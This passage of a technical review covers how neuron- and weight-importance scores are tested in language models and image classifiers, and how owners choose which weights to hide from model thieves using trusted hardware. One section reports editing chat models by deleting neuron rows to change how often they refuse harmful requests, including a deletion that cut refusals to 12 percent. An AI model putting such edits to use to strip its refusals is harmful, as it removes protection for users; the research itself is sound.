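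The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B after each removal. The consensus score averages a row's ranks under IG and LRP.

| Score | Lowest 10% removed | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 5% removed | Highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of IG and LRP | 16.2 | 66.1 | 3,260,000 | 1,540,000 |
| IG | 18.3 | 97.8 | 653,000 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 219 | 830 | 611,000 | 8,320,000 |
| Mean activation | 8,689 | 139,874 | 715,000 | 931,000 |
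| Wanda | 20,000 | 360,083 | 38,100 | 976,000 |
| Weight magnitude | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | 2,030,000 |
| Random | 40,100 | 762,286 | 101 | 645,000 |

IG and the consensus are far better than the activation and weight scores at finding rows that the model can do without. The intact model averages 67 percent accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tasks. Removing the lowest-scoring 30 percent of rows lowers the average to 39 percent with the consensus, compared with 32 percent when the rows are chosen at random. However, 30 percent is more than anyone would remove in practice without retraining. When 10 percent of rows are removed, the model averages 58 percent with IG but only 33 percent with LRP, barely better than the 31 percent with random removal.

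Removing the highest-ranked rows separates the scores much less clearly. Removing the top 30 percent by any score, or a random 30 percent, leaves the model worse than guessing, so the differences in the last column mean little. At 30 percent, LRP does the most damage, and plain weight magnitude does more than IG. At 5 percent, IG does slightly more damage than LRP.

Mean activation also does well at 5 percent. Removing its highest-ranked rows does more damage than removing those of IG or LRP, while random removal gives a perplexity of only 101. Its failure is therefore at the bottom of the ranking, and these results don't rule it out for someone who wants to find a few critical neurons. (Random removal is erratic at this rate. A second set of random removals, which served as the comparison for the lowest-ranked rows, gave 5,647.)

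Eswar and colleagues summarise the two removals by subtracting the first perplexity from the second. Because the second is thousands of times larger for the better scores, the difference barely reflects how well a score finds dispensable rows. LRP has the largest difference at 30 percent, 8.32 million. Dividing the second perplexity by the first instead ranks the consensus first with a ratio of about 23,000, followed by IG with 14,000 and LRP with 10,000.

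### The right layers or the right rows

The results for LRP change when the controls are matched by layer. The next table compares perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows with perplexity after removing the same number of random rows from each layer.

| Model | LRP | Random rows, LRP's layer counts | IG | Random rows, IG's layer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 830 | 459 | 97.8 | 1,301 |
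| Qwen3-8B | 724 | 649 | 229 | 3,239 |

IG does 13 to 14 times better than its control, so it can distinguish between rows in the same layer. LRP does slightly worse than its control, which removes random rows from the same layers, so its large advantage over plain random removal seems to come from choosing layers that the model can spare. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus and conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain the consensus's success. That seems right for the consensus and for IG, but not for LRP.

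They ran no such controls for mean activation, Wanda or weight magnitude, so the choice of layers may also explain these scores' poor results. Wanda and weight magnitude give higher scores to late layers, so the lowest-ranked rows are more often in earlier layers, where IG and LRP find most of the important rows. Summing Wanda's scores over a whole row also puts it at a disadvantage, because rows with more inputs tend to get a higher total. Taking the same share of rows from every layer would test these scores more fairly.

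Gemma-3-12B is an exception to the general result. Removing the lowest-scoring 10 percent of rows leaves its perplexity at 19.0 with either Wanda or mean activation, but raises it to 57.1 with IG and 36.3 with LRP. This model probably has many almost inactive rows, which are easy to identify by activation. At 15 percent, Wanda and mean activation do worse than IG, with perplexities of 15,100 and 680 against 69.

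### Stable rankings

Stability alone is not evidence that a score measures importance, though researchers sometimes trust a score because it gives nearly the same ranking on different samples. Ranking neurons by their position in the file, for example, would be perfectly stable. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from 8 passages with rankings from all 128. The correlation was 0.994 for mean activation and 0.9998 for Wanda, the two scores that did badly on dispensable rows. It was 0.965 for IG and 0.913 for LRP.

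Some instability is expected in a score that depends on the data. When Eswar and colleagues computed IG scores on web text instead of Wikipedia, the perplexity after removing the lowest-scoring 30 percent of neurons was 206 rather than 98. This is considerably worse, but still far better than the result with any activation score.

These results support using IG over activation scores to find dispensable neurons in language models, but they are much weaker evidence about tracing. IG is itself a gradient method, and Eswar and colleagues tested no slicing method. LRP, the most similar of their seven scores to a dependency trace, did worse than IG on dispensable rows in three of the five models. The tests also left out gradient times activation, so they can't show whether IG's additional steps justify the extra computation. The IG scores start from a baseline of zero, and the tests remove rows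 by setting them to zero, so a score that starts from averages, as NNSlicer's does, would need a separate test.

### Different rows, same behaviour

Eswar and colleagues then tested whether the scores can identify the rows responsible for a particular behaviour. They tried to make four chat models refuse harmful requests more often by deleting the rows that promote compliance.

They targeted the refusal margin from the previous section, which compares the model's scores for openings such as "Unfortunately" and "Sure". They used LRP or IG to find which rows lowered the margin. They ranked these rows within each layer, subtracted each row's rank on matched harmless prompts, and subtracted a penalty if the row mattered for language in general. They then set the highest-ranked rows to zero, usually 0.5 to 10 percent of the rows.

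The intact Llama 3.1 8B refused 49 percent of hateful requests. It refused 82 percent after the LRP edit and 84 percent after the IG edit, and both edited versions refused less than 2 percent of the matched harmless requests. Deleting rows by mean activation cut refusals of hateful requests to 12 percent.

The edits raised refusals from about 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent on a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The edits for hate and crime also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, originally 51 percent, by between 22 and 34 percentage points.

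Eswar and colleagues compared removing the rows LRP selected with removing random rows from the same layers. On hateful requests, the refusal rate in this run was 81 percent after removing the LRP rows and 27 percent after removing random ones. On medical requests, the rates were 77 percent and 0.3 percent. The LRP rows clearly matter, but the control isn't quite equal, because the LRP selection excluded rows that matter for language in general and the random selection didn't. The medical edit removed 10 percent of the rows, and removing that many at random may leave a model unable to write a refusal at all. The comparison on hateful requests is more convincing because that edit removed only 2 percent of the rows, though removing that many at random still lowered the refusal rate from the intact model's 49 percent.

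LRP and IG produced similar refusal rates with largely different rows. Of all the rows that either method put in its top 1 percent, only 3 to 6 percent were on both lists. That figure would be about 0.5 percent for LRP's list and a random list, so the agreement isn't chance.

A set of neurons that passes the removal test may be only one of several that would. If removing a set changes a behaviour, an analyst can conclude that removing it is sufficient for the change, but not that these are the only neurons responsible. Two scores can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

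### NNSlicer's tests

In one of their practical tests of NNSlicer, Zhang and colleagues used slices and the decision tree described earlier to detect doctored images. They applied each of 17 attacks to 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the doctored images that fooled a ResNet10 classifier. The detector had to separate these from the originals. For comparison, they trained the same kind of tree on effective paths and on raw feature maps, which are the activations of the convolutional layers.

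Precision is the share of flagged images that really are doctored, and recall is the share of doctored images that the detector flags.

| Input to the detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| NNSlicer slices | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Effective paths | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Raw feature maps | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Slices did best on every attack, although their precision fell to 0.65 when the attacker changed a single pixel. With equal numbers of doctored and normal images, a precision of 0.83 and perfect recall mean that the NNSlicer detector flags about 20 percent of normal images, compared with about 49 percent for effective paths. If one image in 1,000 were doctored, NNSlicer would raise about 200 false alarms for every doctored image it caught. The attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew about it.

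The perfect recall is a little puzzling. The trace starts at the output neuron for the label the classifier assigned, so the last layer's connections in a slice reveal that label. A tree that used them would predict the same label as the classifier for every image and detect nothing. The tree must have relied on earlier layers, perhaps because the detector left out the last one.

This test shows that slices contain information about how a network reached its answer, and that effective paths contain less of this information or hold it in a less useful form. It doesn't show that the neurons in a slice caused the answer, because the test didn't involve removing them.

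In the pruning test, Zhang and colleagues chose subsets of the ten classes, traced the network for each subset, and deleted the connections with the smallest total contributions. They removed the same share from every layer so that no method could gain by choosing better layers to prune. After they removed 55 percent of the weights, without retraining, the network still correctly classified about 80 percent of the images in the chosen classes. Pruning by effective paths or by the average weight of a channel gave low accuracy.

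Ranking by individual weight size kept accuracy high only up to about 45 percent pruning, as did NNSlicer when Zhang and colleagues traced all ten classes instead of the chosen ones. This suggests that much of NNSlicer's advantage over weight size comes from tracing only the classes to be kept. The pruned network did much worse on the other classes, which fits that explanation.

Neither test included a gradient score as a baseline, so the results don't show whether the backward trace finds anything that an ordinary gradient would miss. A gradient score can use the same information. An engineer could compute gradient times relative activation for the chosen outputs on the same images, then prune the same share of each layer. Effective paths were the only other method that traced backward, and NNSlicer clearly beat them.

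### Neurons that duplicate or depend on each other

Ranking neurons one by one assumes that each neuron's importance doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a target is the maximum of three neurons that all equal 5. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so a test that removes neurons one at a time would rank all three at the bottom. Removing all three because of their low rank would lower the target to zero.

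Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure this kind of structure with two numbers. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the neurons, Y the target, and I(X; Y) the information that all the neurons together give about the target. The average redundancy is

r = (I(X₁; Y) + … + I(Xₙ; Y)) / I(X; Y)

where each term is the information that one neuron gives by itself. The average vulnerability is

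v = (I(X₁; Y | the others) + … + I(Xₙ; Y | the others)) / I(X; Y)

where each term is the information that disappears when one neuron is removed. The table applies the two measures to systems of three neurons that can each be 0 or 1, except that the last row describes a general pattern.

| System | r | v |
|---|---|---|
| All three neurons copy the target | 3 | 0 |
| Only the first neuron is related to the target, which it copies | 1 | 1 |
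| The target is 1 when an odd number of the neurons are 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Any two neurons reveal the target, but one alone reveals nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the system with copies, removing one neuron at a time misses all three neurons, though looking at each neuron's relation to the target would find them. In the odd-number system, single removals find every neuron, because removing any one destroys all the information, but looking at each neuron's relation to the target finds none. In the last system, neither approach finds anything, and only a test on pairs would.

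Testing every pair is impractical in a large network such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 950 billion pairs of rows. Removing large groups, as in the test at the start of this section, shows the loss when a whole set of copies disappears, but it doesn't identify which neurons were copies. Gutknecht and colleagues' two numbers need far fewer calculations, because the number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. However, these numbers describe the group as a whole and don't rank its members.

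### A few critical neurons

Some language models depend on very few neurons. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) examined 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set neurons to zero one by one, from the top of the ranking down, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

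Masking just three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. The collapse was usually sudden. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, it broke down only after they masked the third of its three critical neurons. They report that any input longer than about ten tokens identifies the same neurons in a given model. Most were in the first or last layers, in the part of the MLP that produces its output.

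A sudden collapse at the third neuron may mean that the three can compensate for one another. But the search adds neurons in a fixed order and never drops one, so the same collapse would happen if the third neuron were critical by itself and the first two hardly mattered. Distinguishing the two explanations would require masking the third neuron alone.

The ranking measures only how much each neuron reacts to noise, without using a target or a gradient, yet it identifies neurons whose removal can destroy the model. Similarly, removing the top 5 percent of neurons ranked by mean activation severely damaged Llama 3.1 8B. The objection about unfamiliar states applies to both results. If a critical neuron always has a very large activation, setting it to zero is an extreme change, and replacing it with its average might do much less harm.

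### Large weights

The same questions arise for single connections. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean one weight, which this report calls a connection. They set the weights of trained image classifiers to zero one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. At most about a quarter of the 10 percent with the largest effect were also among the largest 10 percent by size, compared with the tenth expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

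Part of this low overlap may be noise. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of 0.01 percentage points, and most single weights in a large network affect the classification of few images or none. A ranking by accuracy must therefore contain many ties and near-ties, whose order even a perfect score couldn't reproduce.

The results looked different when Chen and colleagues disturbed many weights together. Some kinds of disturbance to the largest 10 percent of weights cut accuracy by 45 to 80 percent, compared with 3 to 7 percent for the same number of random weights. Yet about a third of these large weights had minimal impact.

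They also removed weights and retrained the rest of the network, which largely answers the objection about unfamiliar states. Without the largest 10 percent, accuracy stayed 10 to 20 percent below its original level however long they trained. They then removed narrower bands of this group one at a time, and the lasting damage came from around the largest 0.1 percent. The networks recovered almost completely after losing any of the other bands.

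## Choosing what to protect against model theft

A company that ships a classifier inside a phone app gives every user the classifier's weights. Someone who copies them from the phone's memory gets the classifier without paying for the training data or computing time. If the company hides some of the weights, an attacker can still try to reconstruct them. Model stealing means copying a model's function using its outputs and any exposed weights. A ranking of neurons or connections might help the company decide what to hide.

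### Why owners hide only part of a model

An owner could run the whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the rest of the device cannot read. This is slow because an ordinary TEE can't use the graphics card (GPU). In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) compared GPU and TEE speeds on a desktop computer, taking 30 images a second as the minimum for real-time use. The image classifier ResNet18 processed 289 images a second on the GPU and fewer than 8 in the TEE. Another classifier, VGG16, processed 103 on the GPU and 1.6 in the TEE.

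TEEs also have little memory. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used two small devices whose TEEs had 64 and 32 megabytes. Some server GPUs have their own secure mode, but *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put the price of such a GPU at about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer card.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, can be even slower. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who developed NNSlicer, cite a system that takes about 300 seconds to run a model on small images of handwritten digits.

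Partial protection can save most of this cost. Suppose that calculations take 30 times as long in a TEE as on a GPU, which is the figure Zhang, Gong and colleagues use. If a share s of the computation runs in the TEE, the model takes

(1 − s) + 30s

times as long as it would on the GPU alone, ignoring the time to move data between the two. That is 2.45 times as long for s = 5 percent and 15.5 times for s = 50 percent. An owner who can accept a threefold slowdown has a protection budget of about 7 percent.

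*PrivDNN* (2024) does the same with homomorphic encryption. It encrypts only some of the neurons, considers three schemes for selecting them, and reports savings of up to 97 percent, which would cut a 300-second run to 9 seconds. Such savings come mainly from encrypting few neurons. The owner has to test security separately, because it depends on which neurons are encrypted.

### What the attacker holds

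A test of security means little without a description of the attacker, and the studies here assume very different ones.

| Study | Exposed weights | Data | Answers from the model | Public pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSlicer | The half that the owner doesn't hide | Up to 50,000 training samples | Not used | Not used |
| *No Privacy Left Outside* | Everything outside the TEE | A small set of samples | Labels, for fewer samples than 1% of the training set | Yes |
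| *TensorShield* | Everything outside the TEE, except scrambled weights | A small set of samples | Labels, for at most 1% of the training set | Yes |

Companies often start from a public pre-trained model, which anyone can download, and train it further on their own data. An attacker who has the public model therefore already knows the approximate values of many of the private weights.

In the last two studies, the attacker sees only the predicted label, not the probabilities. Zhang, Gong and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all show users only the label. All the studies that use TEEs also assume that the TEE is secure.

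### NNSlicer's protection experiment

Some classes are worth more to a model's owner because their images were harder to collect or label. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether NNSlicer could protect such classes. They traced the network for the chosen classes, as in their pruning test, but then hid the highest-ranked connections instead of deleting the lowest-ranked ones.

The attacker received the other half of the parameters and retrained the network for five epochs (passes through the training data) to recover the missing half. Zhang, Li and colleagues varied the number of samples the attacker had, up to 50,000, and also tried choosing which half to hide by effective paths, by weight size and at random.

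With NNSlicer's selection, the attacker's accuracy on the protected classes stayed below 10 percent, even with 50,000 samples. It was above 30 percent with every other selection and reached 90 percent with effective paths.

The other classes remained exposed. Across all classes, the attacker did better against NNSlicer's selection than against hiding the largest weights. Suppose an owner protects three classes out of ten, and the attacker gets 5 percent accuracy on those and 90 percent on the rest. The stolen copy is then right 64.5 percent of the time, which is a good result for the owner only if the three protected classes hold most of the value.

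Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the exposed half is nearly immune to theft, but the attack they tested was too weak to support this. The simulated attacker in NNSlicer's experiment trained for only five epochs, while Sun and colleagues typically train theirs for 100. It also had no public model to supply plausible weights for the hidden half.

The 10 percent figure is a reason for doubt. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't name the dataset for this experiment, but their pruning test used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and exactly 50,000 training images. If they used it here too, the best-equipped attacker had the whole training set and still did worse on the protected classes than random guessing. The exposed weights may have favoured the other classes so strongly that five epochs of training couldn't correct them.

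In that case the exposed weights were a handicap, and a sensible attacker would discard them. Someone with a full-size training set of 50,000 labelled images can train a good new classifier. Zhang, Gong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to about 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, though they started from a public model. NNSlicer's experiment didn't include an attacker who ignores the exposed weights, so it can't show how much protection the owner gets.

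The experiment shows only that NNSlicer's selection was clearly the best of the four compared under one attack. The comparison didn't include a gradient score. It also tested only the case where 50 percent of the weights were hidden, which is far above the budget calculated earlier if half of the weights means half of the computation.

### Five ways to divide a model

*No Privacy Left Outside* tests partial protection against an attacker with much less data and a much better starting point. Three of its eight authors also worked on NNSlicer. The team reviewed 15 published systems that divide a model between a TEE and a GPU, excluded five that didn't fit their assumptions, and sorted the rest into five categories by what the TEE hides. They then attacked one system from each category, with the settings its developers recommend or use.

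Their simulated attacker starts from a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture, copies in whatever weights are exposed, and trains the result on the labels the victim model returns. They ran the attack on three classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four image datasets, for 12 cases. The table gives the mean accuracy of the stolen copies, and the mean of the 12 ratios of each copy's accuracy to that of a copy made with everything hidden.

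| What the TEE hides | Setting tested | Accuracy of the copy | Ratio to full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 84% | 4.28 |
| Deep layers | The last layer | 78% | 3.92 |
| Shallow layers | The first four layers | 79% | 4.03 |
| Large weights | The largest 1% of weights, and the ReLUs | 76% | 3.91 |
| Intermediate layers | A random 20% of layers | 73% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear layers | All ReLUs, with the other weights scrambled | 78% | 3.98 |
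| Everything | – | 24% | 1 |

None of the five comes close to full shielding. Scrambling the weights outside the TEE didn't help much either, because an attacker with the public model could recover 95 percent of them.

The paper's summary figures vary. Its introduction gives 4.24 for no shielding and a range of 3.76 to 3.92 for the existing systems, but that range leaves out two of the five systems. For the non-linear layers, its table of results gives an average of 4.28, but the 12 individual ratios average 3.98. In a later evaluation with more models, Li and colleagues report a range of 3.85 to 4.56, and 4.57 for no shielding.

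The ratios also depend on the query limit. An attacker who can get labels for only a few hundred images does badly against full shielding, which makes every ratio large. With more queries, the fully shielded model would leak more and the ratios would shrink. The accuracies are easier to interpret. Partial protection lowers the copy's accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, and full shielding lowers it by 60.

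### How much the owner would have to hide

These settings hide very little, so they can't show whether the systems choose the wrong parts or too few. Zhang, Gong and colleagues therefore enlarged the hidden part until the attack did about as badly as against full shielding. They did the same for membership inference, which tries to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. They left out the non-linear category because it has no adjustable size.

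| What the TEE hides | Computation to hide against stealing | Computation to hide against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 82% | 17% |
| Shallow layers | 95% | 68% |
| Large weights | 91% | 56% |
| Random intermediate layers | 95% | 42% |

At these shares, protecting only part of the model against theft saves almost nothing. Ranking the weights by size works little better than choosing layers at random, and at least 61 percent of the computation had to be hidden in each of the 12 cases.

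What to protect also depends on the threat. Hiding the last few layers works fairly well against membership inference but badly against model theft, so an owner has to decide which attack to prevent before ranking which parts of the model to protect.

No fixed share of hidden computation protects every model. An owner protecting AlexNet by hiding its deep layers would have to hide 39 percent of the computation on two of the datasets and all of it on the other two. Zhang, Gong and colleagues found no way to predict the share without running the attack.

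*No Privacy Left Outside* did not test slicing. It cites NNSlicer for the term "model slice", but none of its five categories of methods uses a dependency trace to choose weights. Choosing weights by a trace might still require hiding a much smaller share of them than choosing by size does. NNSlicer did beat selection by weight size in its own experiment, but the attacker there had no public model, and a public model changes which weights are worth hiding.

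### Importance and secrecy value

The importance of a part is the accuracy that the owner's model loses without it, which is what the removal tests in the previous section measure. Its secrecy value is the accuracy that an attacker loses when the owner hides it. If A(H) is the best accuracy an attacker can reach when the owner hides the set H, then the secrecy value of another part k is

A(H) − A(H ∪ {k})

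Hiding an important layer may do little to prevent theft. Suppose that the first layer of a classifier detects edges. The layer is important because removing it would ruin the classifier. But a public model for photographs has almost the same edge detectors, so an attacker who can't see the layer will copy the public version and lose almost no accuracy.

A part can also be private and important, yet easy to relearn. The last layer of a ResNet18 with ten classes has 512 inputs and 10 outputs, which makes 5,120 connections out of about 11 million parameters in the network. The classifier can't work without this layer. But the earlier layers turn each image into 512 useful numbers, so an attacker who has all of them may need only a few hundred labelled images to fit a new last layer.

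The value of hiding one part of a network depends on which other parts are hidden. If either of two layers would give an attacker the same information, hiding only one doesn't protect that information, so the owner has to hide both. Ranking parts one at a time can miss such pairs, much as removing neurons one at a time misses neurons that duplicate each other.

NNSlicer's scores measure contribution to the chosen outputs on the owner's data. They don't account for the public model or what an attacker could relearn, so they are only a guide to importance.

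### TensorShield

Sun and colleagues designed a score for secrecy value. It ranks tensors, which here are the blocks of weights that belong to single layers. For tensor k, the score is

Iₖ = [ (1/n) × Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ ] × [ 1 − cos(f(V, k), f(P, k)) ]

The sum covers the n weights in the tensor. L is the training loss, and Δwᵢ is the latest change that training made to weight i. V is the private "victim" model, P is the public one, and f is Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the parts of an image that matter to a decision. Sun and colleagues call the second factor the attention transition. ("Attention" here means these heat maps and has nothing to do with attention layers.)

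Each term in the first factor multiplies a weight's gradient by its latest change, which gives a first-order estimate of how much that update altered the loss. This measures influence on the loss rather than on a chosen set of neurons. If Δwᵢ is the new value minus the old one, the sum is negative when an update lowers the loss, so an implementer should rank tensors by the sum's absolute value.

Dividing by n stops large tensors from ranking high just because they have more weights. Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker can often retrain large tensors easily.

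The second factor compares the two heat maps using their cosine similarity. If they have the same pattern, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero, however important the tensor is. The cosine falls toward 0 as the patterns diverge.

For example, suppose tensor A has 1,000 weights whose terms add up to 12, and tensor B has 100 weights whose terms add up to 3. Judged by these totals, A is four times as important as B. Suppose also the cosine is 0.95 for A and 0.4 for B.

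| Tensor | Total | Total divided by n | 1 − cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| B | 3 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.018 |

B now scores 30 times as high as A, mostly because A is nearly the same in the public model.

### How TensorShield decides how much to hide

The score ranks the tensors but doesn't determine how many to hide. Sun and colleagues choose that number, k, by hiding the top k tensors and simulating an attack on the rest. They aim for a k at which the attacker's copy has an accuracy within one percentage point of what an attacker gets when the whole model is shielded.

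A full simulation takes about 100 epochs, and they would need one for every k. They noticed that the first few epochs are usually enough, so they compare the copy's starting loss and its early rate of decline with those for full shielding. This takes 10.9 epochs on average and cuts evaluation time by 89 percent. In one example with VGG16, the loss started much lower with only 3 or 5 hidden tensors than with everything hidden. With 7, it fell more gradually than with everything hidden, and with 9 it fell at about the same rate. Once a set of tensors is large enough, they try to hide a smaller part of each one.

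The TensorShield paper compared its score with two others by hiding tensors in the order each score ranked them until the attack failed. One was integrated gradients (IG). The other, from ElasticTrainer, a system that speeds up training on small devices, multiplies the gradient by the change in the weight, without TensorShield's two corrections. TensorShield hid 88 percent fewer parameters than IG and 70 percent fewer than ElasticTrainer. The reported differences imply that IG hid roughly 58 percent of the parameters on average, ElasticTrainer 25 percent and TensorShield 7 percent.

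As the previous section described, IG was far better than activation scores for finding rows that a language model could do without. Here it was the worst of three scores for choosing what to hide. This is good evidence that a score can measure importance well and still be a poor guide to what to hide, though the two experiments used different models.

Some of the difference may come from the way of counting. If a score ranks a very large tensor near the top, the defense has to hide all of it, and dividing by n makes such tensors less likely to rank high. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes), TensorShield left out five tensors that ElasticTrainer's score had selected, three because the public model had similar ones and two because of their size.

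On the same model, hiding about 8 percent of the weights matched full shielding, while hiding four deep layers with more than 85 percent of the weights did not. The location of the hidden weights can therefore matter much more than their number.

Across all tests, the average accuracy of the stolen copies was 1.03 times what it was with full shielding. On a phone-class device, TensorShield ran 4.3 times as fast on average as a system that keeps the whole model in the TEE. Part of this speedup comes from scrambling some of the critical tensors and running them on the GPU when that is quicker, rather than from better selection.

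The results may overstate the method's security. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of attack to choose which tensors to hide and to test the protection, so an attacker with a different method, more queries or a better public model might do better. Their private models were also fairly weak, so the private weights may have contained less to steal. Their ResNet18 had an accuracy of 61 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with about 80 percent in *No Privacy Left Outside*.

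They didn't test a dependency trace. In principle, a trace could replace the first factor of the score, with the comparison to the public model kept as is. The score would then combine NNSlicer's choice of target classes with some measure of secrecy.

### Separating private weights before training

Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that owners choose what to hide too late. An owner usually trains the whole model on private data before choosing which part to hide. By then, training has changed weights throughout the model, so any exposed weight may reveal something about the private data.

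Their own method, TEESlice, reverses the order. It keeps a public model unchanged as a backbone and adds small private layers, which are the only parts that learn from the private data. The TEE hides all of these layers, so the exposed weights contain nothing that an attacker couldn't download. (They call the private layers slices, but no trace selects them.)

The procedure is as follows:

1. Add a private layer between every pair of backbone layers that are fewer than three layers apart. Each private layer is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds.
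2. Multiply the output of each private layer by an adjustable number, α. Train the private layers and the α values together, with a penalty for complexity.
3. Delete the private layers whose α is below 0.05.
4. Delete a few more with the smallest α and retrain. Repeat this as long as the accuracy stays within 1 percent of the original model's.

TEESlice still needs an importance score, α, but only to make the hidden part smaller. A poor score would reduce accuracy or speed without exposing private weights, whereas with NNSlicer or TensorShield it can leave valuable weights unprotected.

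The activations passed between the TEE and the GPU also need protection, because they could reveal what the private layers compute. The TEE adds a random number to each activation before sending it. For example, suppose a backbone layer multiplies its input by 3, the activation is 5 and the random number is 7. The GPU receives 12 and returns 36. The TEE subtracts 3 × 7 = 21, which it can calculate in advance, and gets the correct result, 15. The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, so the masked number reveals nothing about the activation. Masking works only for linear layers, so the ReLUs stay in the TEE.

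### What TEESlice costs

On average, the TEE has to do 4.95 percent of the computation, compared with 82 to 95 percent for the four adjustable methods when they resist stealing equally well. The next table gives the speed in images per second, with ranges across the four datasets.

| Original model | Everything in the TEE | TEESlice | Everything on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 41–86 | 495 |
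| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 47–65 | 289 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 42–73 | 103 |

TEESlice is fast enough for real-time use in every case. The gain for VGG16 comes partly from changing the model, because TEESlice always uses a ResNet18 backbone, which runs about five times as fast as VGG16 in the TEE. The ResNet18 row is a fairer comparison, and there TEESlice is 6 to 9 times as fast as full shielding.

The share of computation is only a rough guide to running time. The private layers account for 40 percent of the running time, moving data between the TEE and the GPU for 36 percent, the ReLUs for 21 percent, and the backbone's work on the GPU for less than 3 percent. If a trace led an owner to hide a small number of connections spread over many layers, transfers could take more time than calculation.

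Stolen copies of models protected by TEESlice had a mean accuracy of 29 percent, compared with 24 percent for copies of fully shielded models. Zhang, Gong and colleagues consider the two comparable, although the TEESlice copies were more accurate in 8 of the 12 cases. When they gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries, they found no statistically significant difference.

On average, the protected models are about as accurate as the originals. The largest loss was for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 79.9 to 76.8 percent, which is more than the 1 percent tolerance in step 4 should allow.

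They also tested TEESlice on BART, a language model, using three tasks with two possible answers each. In SST-2 the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, in MRPC it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in RTE it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copies.

| Protection | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 92.6% | 85.1% | 66.8% |
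| TEESlice | 50.9% | 68.6% | 46.9% |
| Everything hidden | 50.9% | 68.9% | 48.4% |

About two-thirds of the MRPC pairs mean the same thing, so none of the copies made against TEESlice does much better than always giving the same answer. The TEE did less than a tenth of the computation that full shielding needs.

BART is small by current standards, but Li and colleagues extend the method to large language models through LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Many companies already adapt language models this way, so their private weights are already separate from the original model's. Li and colleagues report the same level of protection as full shielding.

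TEESlice's main limitation is that it needs a suitable public backbone and a new training run. An owner who can't retrain a finished model still has to choose which of its weights to hide.

### A procedure for choosing what to hide

Zhang, Gong and colleagues define the best choice as the cheapest one that is almost as secure as hiding everything. With A(H) as before, the owner looks for the hidden set H with the lowest running cost for which

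A(H) − A(everything) < Δ

where Δ is the extra accuracy that the owner is willing to let an attacker gain. (They use the absolute difference, but an owner has no reason to reject a set that is safer than expected.)

They consider the search for this set too expensive because it has to start again for every model and dataset. That is a strong objection to looking for a general rule. It is weaker for a company with one valuable model, especially if the first few epochs of a simulated attack predict the result as well as Sun and colleagues found. Such a company could proceed as follows:

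1. Fix the attacker. Decide how many labelled samples, queries and epochs to allow, and include the public model from which the private one started.
2. Simulate theft with everything hidden and with nothing hidden. If the two results are close, the exposed weights give the attacker little and hiding them isn't worth the cost.
3. Rank the parts of the model with a score that takes the public model into account.
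4. Hide the highest-ranked parts, starting with a small share such as 5 percent of the computation.
5. Simulate theft again, once from the exposed weights and once without them, and use the more accurate copy. The second run guards against the problem in NNSlicer's experiment, where the exposed weights may have held the attacker back.
6. If the copy is more than Δ better than the one made with everything hidden, hide more and repeat step 5.
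7. Hide a random selection of the same size as a control. If it protects the model equally well, the ranking has added nothing.
8. Test the final choice with a different kind of attack from the one in step 5, because the selection may have adapted to that attack's weaknesses.
9. Measure the speed on the real device, including data transfers. If the model is too slow, retrain it with separate private layers or keep it on a server.

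## Choosing what to protect against hardware faults

Hardware faults can damage a model even if nobody attacks it. Radiation, electrical noise or an ageing chip sometimes flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. A flip in a stored weight affects every calculation that uses the weight until someone reloads the model, while a flip during a calculation affects only that result and whatever follows from it. Either could make a car's classifier misread a road sign, but full protection is too expensive for many devices.

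### Keeping copies

The standard remedy is triple modular redundancy (TMR), which stores or computes a value three times and takes a majority vote on each bit. If the copies are 0101, 1101 and 0101, the vote gives 0101. A bit in the result is wrong only if it flips in at least two copies. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance of this is about 3p², or 3 in 100 million when p is 1 in 10,000.

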